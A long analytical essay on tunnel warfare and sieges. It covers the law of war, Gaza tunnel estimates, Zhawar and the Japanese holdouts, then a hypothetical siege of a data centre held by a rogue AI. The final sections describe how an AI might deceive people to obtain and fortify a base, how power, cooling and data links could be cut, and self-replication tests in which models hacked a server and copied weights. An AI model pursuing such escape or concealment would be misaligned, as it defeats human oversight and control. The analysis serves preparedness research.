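Most of the modern rules are in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their first Additional Protocol of 1977. Russia and Ukraine have joined the Protocol. Israel has not, but the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law concluded that the Protocol's main rules on attacks and starvation bind every state.

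Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objectives. A command tunnel remains a military objective when families shelter in it, but the families do not become lawful targets. The rule of proportionality in Article 51 of Additional Protocol I also bans an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test depends on what the commander could reasonably have known beforehand, and no treaty sets a numerical threshold.

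Attackers must also do everything feasible to check a target, choose the means that will harm the fewest civilians, and give a warning unless circumstances do not permit. A warning is of little use to hostages, who can't leave. Defenders must, as far as they can, move civilians away from military sites.

Taking hostages and using civilians as shields are both illegal, but an attacker still has his own legal duties when a defender does either. Lawyers disagree about how much the defender's crime should count in judging proportionality. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli scholar of the law of war, argued that the test has to allow for the higher civilian toll that shielding causes. The objection is that civilians would then lose protection because someone else had forced them into danger.

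### May a besieger starve a mixed garrison?

Article 54 of the Protocol bans starving civilians as a method of warfare. Surrounding and starving soldiers is legal, so the dispute is about places that contain both soldiers and civilians. On a narrow reading, the besieger breaks the rule only if he intends to starve the civilians. If his target is the garrison, the civilians' hunger is incidental harm, which he must keep proportionate. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* accepts starving enemy forces within such limits.

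Tom Dannenbaum, an American legal scholar, argued for a broader reading in *Siege Starvation* (2021). A besieger who knowingly cuts off food to everyone is using the civilians' hunger, regardless of who he hopes will surrender. The Protocol lets him deny food that feeds only the armed forces, but a mixed population's food also feeds civilians. Dannenbaum's reading fits the text better, because the narrow one would let a besieger starve a whole town by naming its garrison as his target.

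The broader reading is hard to apply, however, because fighters can take whatever enters. If 2,500 fighters seize the 1,000 daily rations meant for 1,000 civilians, each fighter gets 40 per cent of a ration and the civilians get nothing. Evacuation avoids this, but the Fourth Geneva Convention requires both sides only to "endeavour" to agree on removing the wounded, the sick, children and the elderly, not to succeed. The ICRC holds that besiegers must let civilians leave and that relief must be able to reach those who remain.

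### The accusations over Gaza

On 9 October 2023, Israel's defence minister, Yoav Gallant, ordered a "complete siege" of Gaza, with no electricity, food or fuel. Israel later let in aid, but the amounts varied greatly. In November 2024, International Criminal Court judges issued arrest warrants for Gallant and Netanyahu. They found reasonable grounds to believe that both were responsible for using starvation as a method of warfare. They also issued a warrant for the Hamas commander Mohammed Deif, on charges that included taking hostages. Netanyahu's office called the accusations against Israel "absurd and false".

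In August 2025, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, the UN-backed system for measuring hunger, found famine in the area around Gaza City. Israel's foreign ministry denied there was a famine and said the finding rested on Hamas's lies. Israel has also long accused Hamas of stealing aid. Theft could justify inspections and closer control of deliveries, but not stopping food for a whole population. On 19 October 2025, after the attack on its troops in Rafah, Israel announced a halt to aid to Gaza. Ynet's *'Ceasefire does not need rescuing,' top official says* describes the aim as pressing Hamas over the hostages. Halting aid for that purpose is close to what the ban on starving civilians as a method of warfare forbids, although deliveries soon resumed.

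Amnesty International said in September 2024 that the demolition of homes and farmland along Gaza's eastern edge should be investigated as the war crime of wanton destruction. The Israeli army says Hamas put tunnels and weapons in and under civilian buildings. A tunnel can justify demolishing the house above it, but that doesn't establish whether each of the thousands of other demolitions was necessary.

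### What captives gain for the defenders

In Gaza, hostages protected some places for a while, but not the tunnel network as a whole. The Israeli army avoided certain streets and tunnels but bombed, flooded and demolished others for two years. Captors also had to decide how secret to keep a hostage's location. If Israel knew roughly where a hostage was, it might hold its fire, but it might also plan a rescue. Keeping the location completely secret prevented a rescue but lost the protection, as happened in Khan Younis.

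Hostages and civilians protect a stronghold only if the attacker cares about them. Israel reportedly spared a whole area because of one hostage, but in 2021 it bombed tunnels under a Gaza City street where many Palestinians lived. The presence of families did not stop the bombardment of Azovstal, and it gave the garrison on Okinawa almost no protection. Governments have plainly valued some of these civilians more than others, although the law protects them all equally.

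Hamas gained more from bargaining. The last 20 living hostages came home on 13 October 2025 under a ceasefire in which Israel released some 2,000 prisoners and detainees. But a captor can trade each hostage only once, and a dead hostage is worth much less to him. Six days later, Israel launched airstrikes on camps in central Gaza that it had largely spared while living hostages were there. By the following summer, Israeli soldiers were destroying tunnels where Hamas had held hostages, according to JNS's *IDF destroys Hamas tunnel used to hold Oct. 7 hostages in Gaza* (2026).

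## Judging whether a network is finished

After three years of bombing, flooding and demolition in Gaza, nobody can say with much confidence how much of the tunnel network still works. Israeli officials have put the destroyed share at from a fifth to more than half, and some of the changes between estimates may have little to do with changes in the tunnels. Attackers can judge a network finished too early or, if they wait until no defenders remain, too late. In Afghanistan, troops celebrated the destruction of a cave base that was working again within weeks. On some Pacific islands, Japanese soldiers were still hiding years after the Americans had won.

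### Why damage underground is hard to measure

Damage to a tunnel is harder to assess than damage to a bridge, where a pilot can photograph the gap. A crater above a tunnel shows only where the bomb landed, and a blocked shaft doesn't show whether the gallery below has another exit. Lieutenant Colonel Y. of Israel's Southern Command told Israel Hayom that underground "you have no real sense of whether you accomplished the mission". He described the work as trial and error, followed by waiting to see how the enemy responds.

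The percentage destroyed also depends on the estimate of the network's total length. If engineers destroyed 100 kilometres of tunnel, they destroyed 25 per cent of a 400-kilometre network but only 14 to 18 per cent of one that is 560 to 720 kilometres long. Israel's estimate rose by about that much during the war, so the percentage could have fallen without Hamas repairing anything. The later estimate may still be wrong. Around the end of 2025, heavy rain made the ground collapse in northern Gaza, and the army suspected that the hole led to a major tunnel it had not known about, according to Days of Palestine's *Israeli Assessments Reveal Limited Success in Destroying Gaza Tunnels* (2026).

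Even an accurate percentage of tunnel length destroyed is a poor measure of what the defenders have lost, because they need connections between rooms more than they need length. Suppose ten rooms lie along a single tunnel, one kilometre apart, so that people can walk underground between any of the 45 pairs of rooms. If the attacker destroys the last kilometre, one room is cut off and 36 pairs stay connected. If he destroys the middle kilometre instead, only 20 pairs do. In both cases he has destroyed 11 per cent of the tunnel. A short bypass around the break would reconnect all 45 pairs and barely change the percentage.

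### Estimates of the damage in Gaza

Most published estimates come from unnamed officials. JNS's *Up to 40% of Hamas tunnels damaged or destroyed* relays a Wall Street Journal report from January 2024, and Middle East Eye's *Israel estimates 'only a quarter of Hamas tunnels destroyed' since war began* cites officials who spoke to the Israeli news site Mako. Days of Palestine relays a report by another Israeli site, Walla, and Al Manassa's *Israel needs two more years to destroy Gaza tunnels, military source says* (2026) cites Israel's Channel 12. Only Israel Katz, the defence minister, published his figure under his own name.

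| Date | Claimant | Share of tunnels | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Israeli and American officials | 20–40% | Damaged or unusable |
| April 2025 | Israeli security officials | 25% | Destroyed |
| October 2025 | Katz | About 60% | Still existing |
| January 2026 | Israeli security officials | About half | Reached by search and demolition, or destroyed on the Israeli-held side only |
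| February 2026 | Israeli military source | About half | Dealt with |

The table does not show steady progress from 20 per cent to half. The April 2025 estimate is near the bottom of the range from 15 months earlier, although Israel had been fighting for most of that time. The officials who spoke to Mako said construction had continued, so Hamas had repaired or dug some tunnels. But the 2024 range included damaged tunnels, and the 2025 figure apparently counted only destroyed ones. Ynet noted that officials in 2024 could not measure the damage precisely because they did not know the network's total length.

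If Katz meant that Israel had destroyed the other 40 per cent, the share destroyed had risen by 15 percentage points in six months. In a 600-kilometre network, that is 90 kilometres, or nearly 500 metres a day. That pace is not impossible, since several divisions were fighting in Gaza for part of that time, but Katz and the earlier officials were more likely counting in different ways. Katz published no data, according to The Media Line, and he used the figure to support an order making tunnels the army's central task in the territory it held. The week before, he had told US Vice President JD Vance that more than 60 per cent of the tunnels were left, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Katz tells JD Vance that over 60% of Hamas tunnels left*.

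Journalists also disagree about what Walla's January 2026 report meant by half. Days of Palestine took it to mean half of the whole network. The Times of Israel, as quoted in Legal Insurrection's *Israel ‘Racing Against Time’ to Destroy Gaza Terror Tunnels* (2026), took it to mean half of the tunnels on the Israeli side of the Yellow Line. Israel then held 53 per cent of Gaza. If 600 kilometres of tunnel were spread evenly across Gaza, the first reading would give 300 kilometres and the second 159.

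The army says it destroyed "most of the underground infrastructure". Ynet's *Israel Gaza tunnel hunt slows as Hamas regains foothold in central Strip* cites both that claim and reports of at least five more tunnels discovered in a single week. The claim could still be true, but the army would need to know the total size of the network to be sure.

### The race between clearing and digging

Since the ceasefire, the army has mostly announced lengths instead of percentages, which are more concrete but don't add up to a total. On 2 September 2026, it said it had dismantled more than 26 kilometres of tunnel since the previous October. i24NEWS's *Over 26 kilometers of underground tunnels dismantled by the IDF in Gaza* presents this as the figure for all the territory east of the Yellow Line, whereas Fabian's report on a tunnel destroyed in northern Gaza attributes it to the northern brigade and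 the Yahalom engineers. The narrower version is more plausible, because the Rafah tunnel where Hamas had kept Hadar Goldin's body and the tunnels at Beit Hanoun would alone account for about 27 kilometres.

Other announcements overlap with that one. Israel National News' *In three months* (2026) reports 13 kilometres of tunnel destroyed in three months of a Paratroopers Brigade mission. JNS's *IDF kills more than 100 terrorists in northern Gaza operation* (2026) gives about 8 kilometres in four months for the 99th Division, which includes the northern brigade, so the 26 kilometres probably include some of the same tunnels. On 1 December 2026, the army claimed about 60 kilometres in the Khan Younis area "to date". It gave no starting date, and much of that work may have come before the ceasefire.

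The 26 kilometres average about 80 metres a day, which gives at least a rough idea of how fast Hamas would have to dig to keep up. If the pre-war rate of 6 to 11 metres a day was for one tunnel, Hamas could match that by digging 7 to 13 tunnels at once.

Slower estimates of the digging rate considerably raise the number of tunnels Hamas would have to dig at once to keep pace with the army. CARNET's *Tunnel warfare in the Gaza Strip* repeats an unnamed informant's figure of 4 to 5 metres a day, which would require 16 to 20 diggings. John Spencer's figure of a kilometre a year for a standard tunnel would require about 30. Lieutenant Colonel Y. says Hamas crews now dig by hand, which would raise the number further. The army's clearing rate may also be too low, because if the 26 kilometres cover only the north, it was clearing more than 80 metres a day across Gaza.

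The comparison is also rough because most of the clearing takes place on the Israeli side of the Yellow Line and most of the digging on the other. The army could destroy every tunnel on its side while the rest of the network grows.

Repairs can also restore tunnel much faster than digging creates it. If 15 metres of rubble block a 500-metre gallery, a crew clearing two metres a day reopens it in about eight days, which restores more than 60 metres of usable tunnel per day. Engineers can prevent this by demolishing a tunnel along its whole length, but they seldom have the time on the Hamas-controlled side. In the one-day raid of 18–19 November 2026 that Fabian describes, they blew up only a section of the tunnel that the army said Hamas was restoring.

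Several reports from that autumn describe wider rebuilding. The Times of Israel's *Israel tells US Hamas doesn’t plan to disarm* reports that the army told American officers Hamas had restored much of its network outside Israeli control. In World Israel News' *Hamas quietly rebuilding its terror tunnel networks* (2026), Israeli security sources describe men reopening entrances and repairing damaged passages. The Yeshiva World's *HAMAS REBUILDING* relays a Channel 12 report that some of the work was close to Israeli positions, and that Hamas had set up cameras there facing the troops.

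All these accounts originate with Israeli officials, who were arguing at the time that only military force could disarm Hamas. The accounts are broadly believable, because Hamas had the workers and no Israeli troops were there to stop it. Nobody has published the length of the restored tunnels.

### Zhawar, April 1986

Soviet and Afghan government troops captured the cave base at Zhawar on 19 April 1986 and lost it the same day. The base belonged to the Mujahideen, the guerrillas fighting the Soviet-backed government. It was four kilometres from Pakistan, on a route that carried a fifth of their supplies, according to *The Campaign for the Caves* (Grau and Jalali, 2001). Even people who saw inside disagreed about its size. One participant counted 41 caves up to 10 metres long, while Grau and Jalali describe at least 11 major tunnels, some 500 metres long.

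The campaign to take Zhawar lasted 57 days, but the government side held the base for only five hours. A Soviet colonel named Kutsenko had four hours to destroy it. About 30 metres of rock covered the caves, and his engineers had no time to drill into it, so they stacked some 200 anti-tank mines in the main caves and set them off together. The blast followed the path of least resistance, out through the open mouths. It emptied the caves, made them slightly larger and partly blocked the entrances. The engineers also laid mines around the base and left before dark, as rockets from across the border landed nearby.

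The guerrillas returned the next day. Mines killed the first men to go in, so the others fired mortars and machine guns into the area to set off more, then cleared the rest by hand. Some of the weapons in the caves still worked. In Kabul, the government celebrated with parades and medals, but Zhawar was "back in full operation within weeks". The guerrillas also dug tunnels to connect the caves, after bombs had trapped some of them in one during the battle.

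Capturing the base did hurt the guerrillas, who lost 281 dead and most of the stores they could not carry away. The attacking commanders also had good reason to leave, because they had no reserves left and might have been surrounded. But they had never blocked the road from Pakistan, even with air-dropped mines, so the guerrillas could bring in whatever they needed for repairs. As at Cu Chi, the attackers treated reaching the tunnels as the end of the job.

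### Japanese soldiers who stayed hidden

An attacker can also declare a stronghold finished too late, if he waits until nobody is left alive inside. When the battle of Iwo Jima ended in March 1945, the Americans thought about 300 Japanese remained underground, but by the usual account there were close to 3,000. American soldiers hunted them for months, and the last two surrendered in January 1949, after living partly on food stolen from the garrison. By then, American aircraft had been using the island's airfields for nearly four years.

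Such holdouts, who stay hidden and active after organised resistance ends, have survived much longer elsewhere. Sergeant Shoichi Yokoi hid on Guam for more than 27 years after American forces retook the island in 1944, much of that time in a small underground shelter he had dug. He knew the war was over but was afraid to surrender. Two local men caught him by a river in January 1972.

Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda held out on Lubang, in the Philippines, until March 1974, though he lived in the hills rather than in a tunnel. He thought the leaflets and newspapers announcing the end of the war were tricks. Searchers failed to bring him in, and Japan declared him dead in 1959. He came out when his former commander travelled to the island and read him an order to stop fighting. The garrison at Azovstal also stopped fighting on orders from its own chain of command.

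Onoda and his companions killed about 30 islanders over the years, so a few holdouts can be a serious danger to people nearby. But Onoda's group could not stop anyone from governing Lubang, and Yokoi's shelter was of no use to the Japanese army. Iwo Jima was neutralised as a stronghold in 1945, even though thousands of men were still alive in its tunnels.

### Better tests

Attackers can learn more by asking whether the defenders can still move underground, give orders, get supplies and rebuild. At Zhawar, the guerrillas could do all four within weeks. The last defenders on Iwo Jima could find food for themselves but do little else.

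The answers vary across Gaza. The army says fighters can no longer travel underground from Gaza City to Rafah, but they can still use local routes. In January 2026, six armed men came out of a shaft in Israeli-held Rafah and disappeared into the rubble, and soldiers used two remote-controlled bulldozers to force them out. The incident showed that men could hide there for months, but not that Hamas could move a battalion underground.

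Hamas can still appoint commanders. After Israel killed the head of its Rafah Brigade on 15 September 2026, his successor served for about two months before Israel killed him too. Israel National News' *80,000 operatives* reports that all 17 of Hamas's ministries and 22 of Gaza's 25 municipalities were working again. Those offices are mostly above ground, so they are evidence that the organisation has survived, but not evidence of the state of its tunnels. Israeli officials also say that commanders now meet in hospitals, which Hamas denies. If they do, they may have lost their underground command posts, or they may think Israel is less likely to bomb a hospital.

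Evidence on supplies is thinner. Isaacson (2026), in *Hamas is rebuilding its terror army, report says*, relays a Channel 12 report that Hamas still makes rockets and smuggles equipment from Egypt by drone, but nobody has a precise estimate of how much gets in. Israeli defence officials say Hamas is also short of cash. According to the same account, it has stopped firing rockets because it fears a severe Israeli response. The lack of attacks therefore does not show that it has lost the ability to attack. i24NEWS took Hamas's failure to respond to an Israeli raid as a sign that its capabilities had shrunk, but Hamas may have been avoiding a fight it expected to lose.

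An army that controls the ground can test for rebuilding directly by going back to tunnels it has closed. Suppose that a month later it inspects 30 sealed entrances chosen at random and finds none reopened. If defenders had reopened 10 per cent of all the sealed entrances, the chance of that result would be only about 4 per cent. The army has to repeat the check, because defenders may start digging after the inspectors leave.

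Two separate searches can also help estimate how many entrances are still undiscovered. If one team finds 400 shafts in a district, and a second team, working without the first team's map, finds 300, of which 240 are on that map, then the first team found about 80 per cent of the shafts. That suggests a total of about 500. Together the teams have found 460, which leaves about 40. But the calculation assumes all shafts are equally easy to find, and the best-hidden ones are likely to escape both teams, so the real number left is probably higher.

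## What a siege could cut at a computing site held by a rogue AI

No AI system is known to have taken over a defended site and kept running there while people tried to shut it down. The possibility comes from arguments about what more capable systems might do. If it happened, the besieger would have an advantage over the forces outside Azovstal and Rafah, because a computer room fails within minutes without electricity or cooling, while people can live for days without water. The hard part would be cutting off the site's own reserves and dealing with whoever was protecting it.

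### The argument that an AI could hold a base

The best-known version of the argument is *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which Holden Karnofsky, an American writer on AI risk, published on Cold Takes in 2022. He argued that AI systems with roughly human abilities could overpower civilisation if there were enough of them and they worked together. He assumed that training the first such system would take 10^30 calculations and that running one copy would take 10^14 a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, or run about 300 million copies for a year.

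Karnofsky accepts that switching off the servers would make things harder for the AIs, because most servers might be in a few places that humans could attack. The AIs would therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property, possibly underground, where they could run servers safely. They might pay, deceive or threaten people into renting the servers and buying the land, so that the site looked like an ordinary business. They might also fake records of normal work on a company's own machines, or make a deal with a government. Once the base had allies and weapons, other countries might hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small states.

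He calls the scenario speculative and assumes from the start that the AIs want to defeat humanity and will cooperate to do it. His essay is therefore about whether they could succeed, and it gives no evidence that they would try.

His numbers also suggest that a very large base would be hard to hide, so whoever built one would have to trade size against concealment. Current AI chips can do very roughly 10^15 calculations a second for each kilowatt of electricity, including cooling. At that rate, 300 million copies would need about 30 gigawatts, the output of about 30 large nuclear reactors. A one-megawatt site, which could fit in a warehouse or bunker, could run at most about 10,000 copies. More efficient chips would raise that number, and even 10,000 copies doing skilled work around the clock could do a great deal of harm.

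A base would also need people to maintain it, unless robots could do the work. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers, but only because he is considering the most extreme cases.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, expects people to lose control of AI gradually (*Q&A*, 2026). That would give governments more time to notice a base, but it would also give its builders more time to stock it before anyone was sure it was dangerous.

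A rogue AI would most plausibly get a defended base through a deal with a government, which would already have power stations, air defences and soldiers. A besieger would then be in conflict with a state. If the AI had only private allies, police could probably enter the site long before it was fortified.

### Electricity and fuel

Most data centres buy their electricity from a utility, which can disconnect them at a substation. Batteries typically power the site for a few minutes while diesel generators start. After that, how long the site can run depends on its fuel.

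A site with 100,000 litres of diesel that burns 250 litres an hour can run for 400 hours, or about 17 days. A litre of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a large generator turns roughly 40 per cent of it into electricity, so 250 litres an hour would supply about one megawatt. The other rows in the table use lower efficiencies for smaller generators. All these burn rates are estimates, not measurements from a working data centre.

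| Electrical load | Diesel burned per hour | How long 100,000 litres last |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | 25,000 litres | 4 hours |
| 1 megawatt | 250 litres | 17 days |
| 500 kilowatts | 130 litres | 32 days |
| 100 kilowatts | 30 litres | 139 days |

An AI that switched off nine-tenths of its computers could therefore hold out for more than four months, although it would do much less work. The besieger would have to watch the roads closely, because one 42,000-litre tanker a week would keep the one-megawatt site running at full load indefinitely. Smuggling the same fuel on foot would be much harder, requiring 300 twenty-litre cans a day.

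The calculation fails if the site has its own power source. A small reactor or an underground hydroelectric plant could supply power for far longer than any fuel tank. Solar panels would last too, but supplying a megawatt around the clock would take several hectares of them, in full view. A buried gas pipeline is easy to shut off from outside. Diesel generators need thousands of cubic metres of air an hour at this load, so even those deep in a mountain would need large ducts to the surface.

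The best recent evidence on how data centres cope with attack comes from the Gulf. At the start of March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three sites run by Amazon's cloud computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS said that two sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were "directly struck" and that a drone had landed near the third, in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes them as probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres.

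Reuters' *Amazon's cloud unit says drone strikes damaged UAE, Bahrain facilities* (2026) reports that one UAE site caught fire and lost power. A power fault then disabled a second site. Cloud companies divide each region into separate zones so that one can take over when another fails, but this design is meant for local accidents. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that it failed because two of the UAE's three zones were lost at once.

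On 2 March, AWS expected recovery to be "multiple hours away", according to MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities*. Eight weeks later, AWS expected recovery to take several more months, and its status page listed 37 disrupted services in the UAE (Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026)). A blockaded site could not bring in engineers and equipment from abroad, as AWS could, so similar damage would probably disable it for longer.

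The comparison is limited because the AWS sites were ordinary commercial buildings, and Iran damaged them with explosives instead of cutting off their supplies. Some customers' programs in the UAE still kept running normally, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. An attacker who needs every computer to stop therefore can't treat a large outage as proof of success.

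### Cooling

Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so losing the cooling system affects them much sooner than losing fuel deliveries. Suppose a one-megawatt computer room contains 20 tonnes of equipment, and each kilogram takes about 0.5 kilojoules to warm by one degree. If the heat has nowhere else to go, the equipment warms by a degree every ten seconds. After five minutes it is 30 degrees hotter, and the machines have to slow down or switch off to avoid damage.

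Many data centres cool themselves by evaporating water. A one-megawatt site uses about 36,000 litres a day this way, as much as 12,000 people would drink at three litres each. If the water comes from a public main, the local utility can shut it off, leaving the site to rely on its tanks or a well. Other cooling systems need hardly any water but blow the heat into the air through large radiators and fans.

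Rock conducts heat poorly, so an underground refuge would soon warm up unless it could pipe the computers' heat to the surface or into a river. The outlets would be visible to thermal cameras and much easier to hit than the computers.

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made the same point about ordinary data centres after the Gulf strikes. "If you knock out some of the chillers you can take them fully offline," he said, as quoted by Kahn. The strikes are not direct evidence of this, because AWS blamed its outages on structural damage, water from firefighting and lost power. An AI that controlled its own workload could also respond to a broken chiller by running fewer computers.

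### Data links

Telecommunications companies control the cables that connect a site to the outside world, and can switch them off within minutes if a government orders it. The AI would immediately lose most of its ability to earn money, direct allies or attack other computers, but its calculations inside the site would continue. Similarly, in the third UAE zone in March 2026, customers could not start new virtual machines but existing ones kept working, according to MEED.

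Isolating one site is far easier than disrupting a region's communications. Kahn reports that 17 undersea cables run through the Red Sea and carry most of the data between Europe, Asia and Africa. A single data centre may have only a few cables, and the companies that own them know where they run. The besieger would also have to find radio links and satellite terminals. At Azovstal, one terminal brought in by helicopter kept the garrison in touch with Kyiv.

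A slow link might still let the AI send orders or bargain with a government. The besieger might want to leave one open under close watch, since negotiation helped end the siege of Azovstal. But persuasion is among the abilities people most fear in a capable AI, so every conversation would carry some risk.

### Spare parts, staff and protectors

Cutting off spare parts would take much longer to work. If 5 per cent of a site's chips fail each year and nobody replaces them, about 86 per cent still work after three years. A broken pump or power unit can shut down many chips at once, so the real decline would probably be faster and less steady. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and governments can restrict their sale, but a site stocked beforehand might not need new ones for years.

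Technicians are harder to stockpile than supplies. They change filters, refuel generators and replace failed equipment, and a site could lose part of its capacity within days if they left at a bad moment. They also have families and bank accounts outside the site, and a government could offer them immunity or threaten to prosecute them. It could also tell them that a rogue AI controls the site, since some might believe they work for an ordinary company.

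Protectors matter most where the site's defences depend on them. A loyal government could send fuel through its own territory and shoot at anyone who interfered, but if it withdrew its soldiers, the siege might end that day. Data-centre outages don't show how protectors would behave, but the bribed militiamen around Rafah and the divided loyalties at Tora Bora suggest that a besieger should not count on the outer ring either.

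### What published response plans would cut

Most published work on fighting a rogue AI deals with one that has already spread around the world, so it considers much blunter measures than a siege. Vermeer looked for options that the United States could carry out alone, at short notice and with global reach.

He first considers exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that their electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. The pulse can reach 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre wire and destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, and soil and rock would protect an underground refuge further. Each weapon produces a field near full strength over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 weapons.

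The pulse could wreck power grids, and other nuclear states might think they were under attack and retaliate. Vermeer finds the option very unattractive. He suggests that authorities might instead cut power to a group of data centres or a region if they know the target.

Vermeer's second option is to shut down the internet. One way is to disable the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run these servers are based in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Another way is to physically disconnect the exchanges where networks meet. There are more than 1,500, but Vermeer thinks disabling the largest 10 to 20, along with important groups of undersea cables, could disrupt most traffic.

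An internet shutdown would damage banking, public safety and other essential services, and would make it harder for people to coordinate their response. At best, it would contain the AI without removing it.

The third option is to release other AI tools, either to use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs or to find and delete it. Vermeer thinks these tools are relatively more likely to work, but they are speculative, and one with enough freedom to defeat the rogue AI might itself escape control. They would also need a way into the rogue AI's computers, which the besieger would have closed if it had already cut the data links.

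Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against a globally distributed AI, so governments should plan together in advance and, above all, prevent the crisis. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, so his conclusion has little bearing on the siege of one known site.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, comes closer to a besieger's way of thinking. He lists five things that an AI needs to operate on a global scale: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. His plan for a hostile AI has three levels:

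- Class 0 uses closer monitoring and isolates particular systems, up to a single facility.
- Class 1 shuts down groups of data centres, parts of networks or fleets of robots.
- Class 2 cuts power and production over wide areas, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

He would use the last only against an imminent threat to human control, and only with very strong evidence and approval from the highest political level. He wants governments to make supplies of food, medicine and electricity more resilient to limit the harm from Classes 1 and 2, which should also make leaders more willing to act.

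A defended refuge does not fit neatly into this scheme. It is a single facility, but Gruetzemacher's mildest class assumes that the operator can easily stop the system. His intermediate class depends on authorities controlling the infrastructure the AI uses, and a refuge with its own generators or a friendly government is meant to deny them that control.

Gruetzemacher's most useful advice for a siege is to keep each restriction in place until checks show that the system is no longer dangerous. If authorities restore power and networks before they have removed the threat, he argues, they return to the situation they started with. Iran's reopening of its bombed missile tunnels shows how quickly this can happen even without an AI. But the checks will be hard to satisfy if the system can copy itself or lie dormant.

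Governments are not well prepared to take even the first steps. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four crisis exercises that RAND ran in 2025 with about 50 players, including current and former American officials. In the scenario, the players advised a president after a cyberattack killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

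Before they knew who was to blame, players in the RAND exercises disagreed about how to respond, because measures suited to a Chinese attack could rule out the cooperation with China needed against a rogue AI. They thought isolating suspect data centres was worthwhile whoever was responsible. But they thought the government had little ability to shut down particular systems, and they wanted a list of what to unplug. The exercises show what informed people thought they would need, but not whether isolation would work, because RAND wrote the scenario.

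Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear threshold for declaring an emergency and warns that containment may fail if an AI has gained control of substantial resources before anyone detects it. A besieger would face that problem if the refuge had spent months filling its tanks.

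Other governments would have to act too if the site or its suppliers were abroad. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that a Chinese AI safety framework already recognises loss of control as a danger, and argues that China could build on its existing emergency system. This makes cooperation easier to imagine, but governments that recognise the same danger may still not agree to cut off a particular site.

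These proposals come from a small field. Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, so their agreement on the value of advance planning is weaker support than agreement between two unconnected researchers would be.

### Siege or destruction

Bombing a refuge could stop the AI in minutes, whereas a siege might take weeks. If the AI were about to cause mass deaths through outside systems, waiting for the diesel to run out would be indefensible. Cutting the AI's data links first could make a siege safer, provided the besieger had found them all.

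A siege has the advantage over bombing when authorities aren't sure what they are facing. If they disconnect a data centre by mistake, they can restore its power and compensate its customers, but they can't undo a bombing. In the UAE, AWS eventually said it could not restore data held only in one of the damaged zones, according to StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*. Most customers recovered by using backups or copying data that was still accessible.

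Striking a data centre and switching it off can both harm innocent people. The Gulf strikes interrupted banking, payments and delivery services, and switching off the same data centres would have interrupted them too. Cutting the power cable to one building does much less harm than blacking out the surrounding region, but a rogue AI might choose a site that shares its power supply with a hospital. If staff were trapped inside, the besieger would also have to get them out before the air or cooling failed.

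Capturing the site intact could reveal what the AI had done, who had helped it and whether it had other bases. Players in Smith and colleagues' exercises wanted to capture versions of the AI for study. Explosives and fire could destroy that evidence. A sudden power cut would leave data on the disks but erase most of what was in working memory. A long siege would give the AI time to wipe or encrypt the disks.

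At a deep site, the best compromise may be to disable the cooling and power equipment near the surface, which would stop most of the computers quickly and leave them largely undamaged. The besieger would then need people ready to enter before the defenders could make repairs, and engineers who could remove the disks without turning the machines back on.

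## Where an AI refuge differs from a human garrison

Engineers who removed every disk from a captured refuge would end that siege, but the same AI might still be running in another building. Russia didn't face this problem with the human garrison at Azovstal, since each of the 2,439 prisoners it counted could be in only one place. An AI could also switch itself off for months, and hunger would never drive it out. Researchers have tested how well current models can copy themselves, but there is little direct evidence on most of the other differences, and the arguments rest largely on comparisons with human sieges.

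### Copies outside the site

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are ordinary computer files. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model, so a besieger who takes the site may have captured only one of several copies. This difference probably helps the besieged more than any other.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, gives results for 11 tasks that an AI might need to complete to copy itself. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent. The models were good at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on a new machine and keep their access to it. The tasks were also simplified, and the models were tested on each one separately. An AI with a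 60 per cent chance of completing each of four steps in a row would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time.

In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, reported a test that joined the steps together. They told AI models to break into a deliberately weak server and set up a working copy of a model there:

| Model | Weights it copied | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
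|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Another model's | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Another model's | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Another model's | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Another model's | 36 | 12 | 33% |

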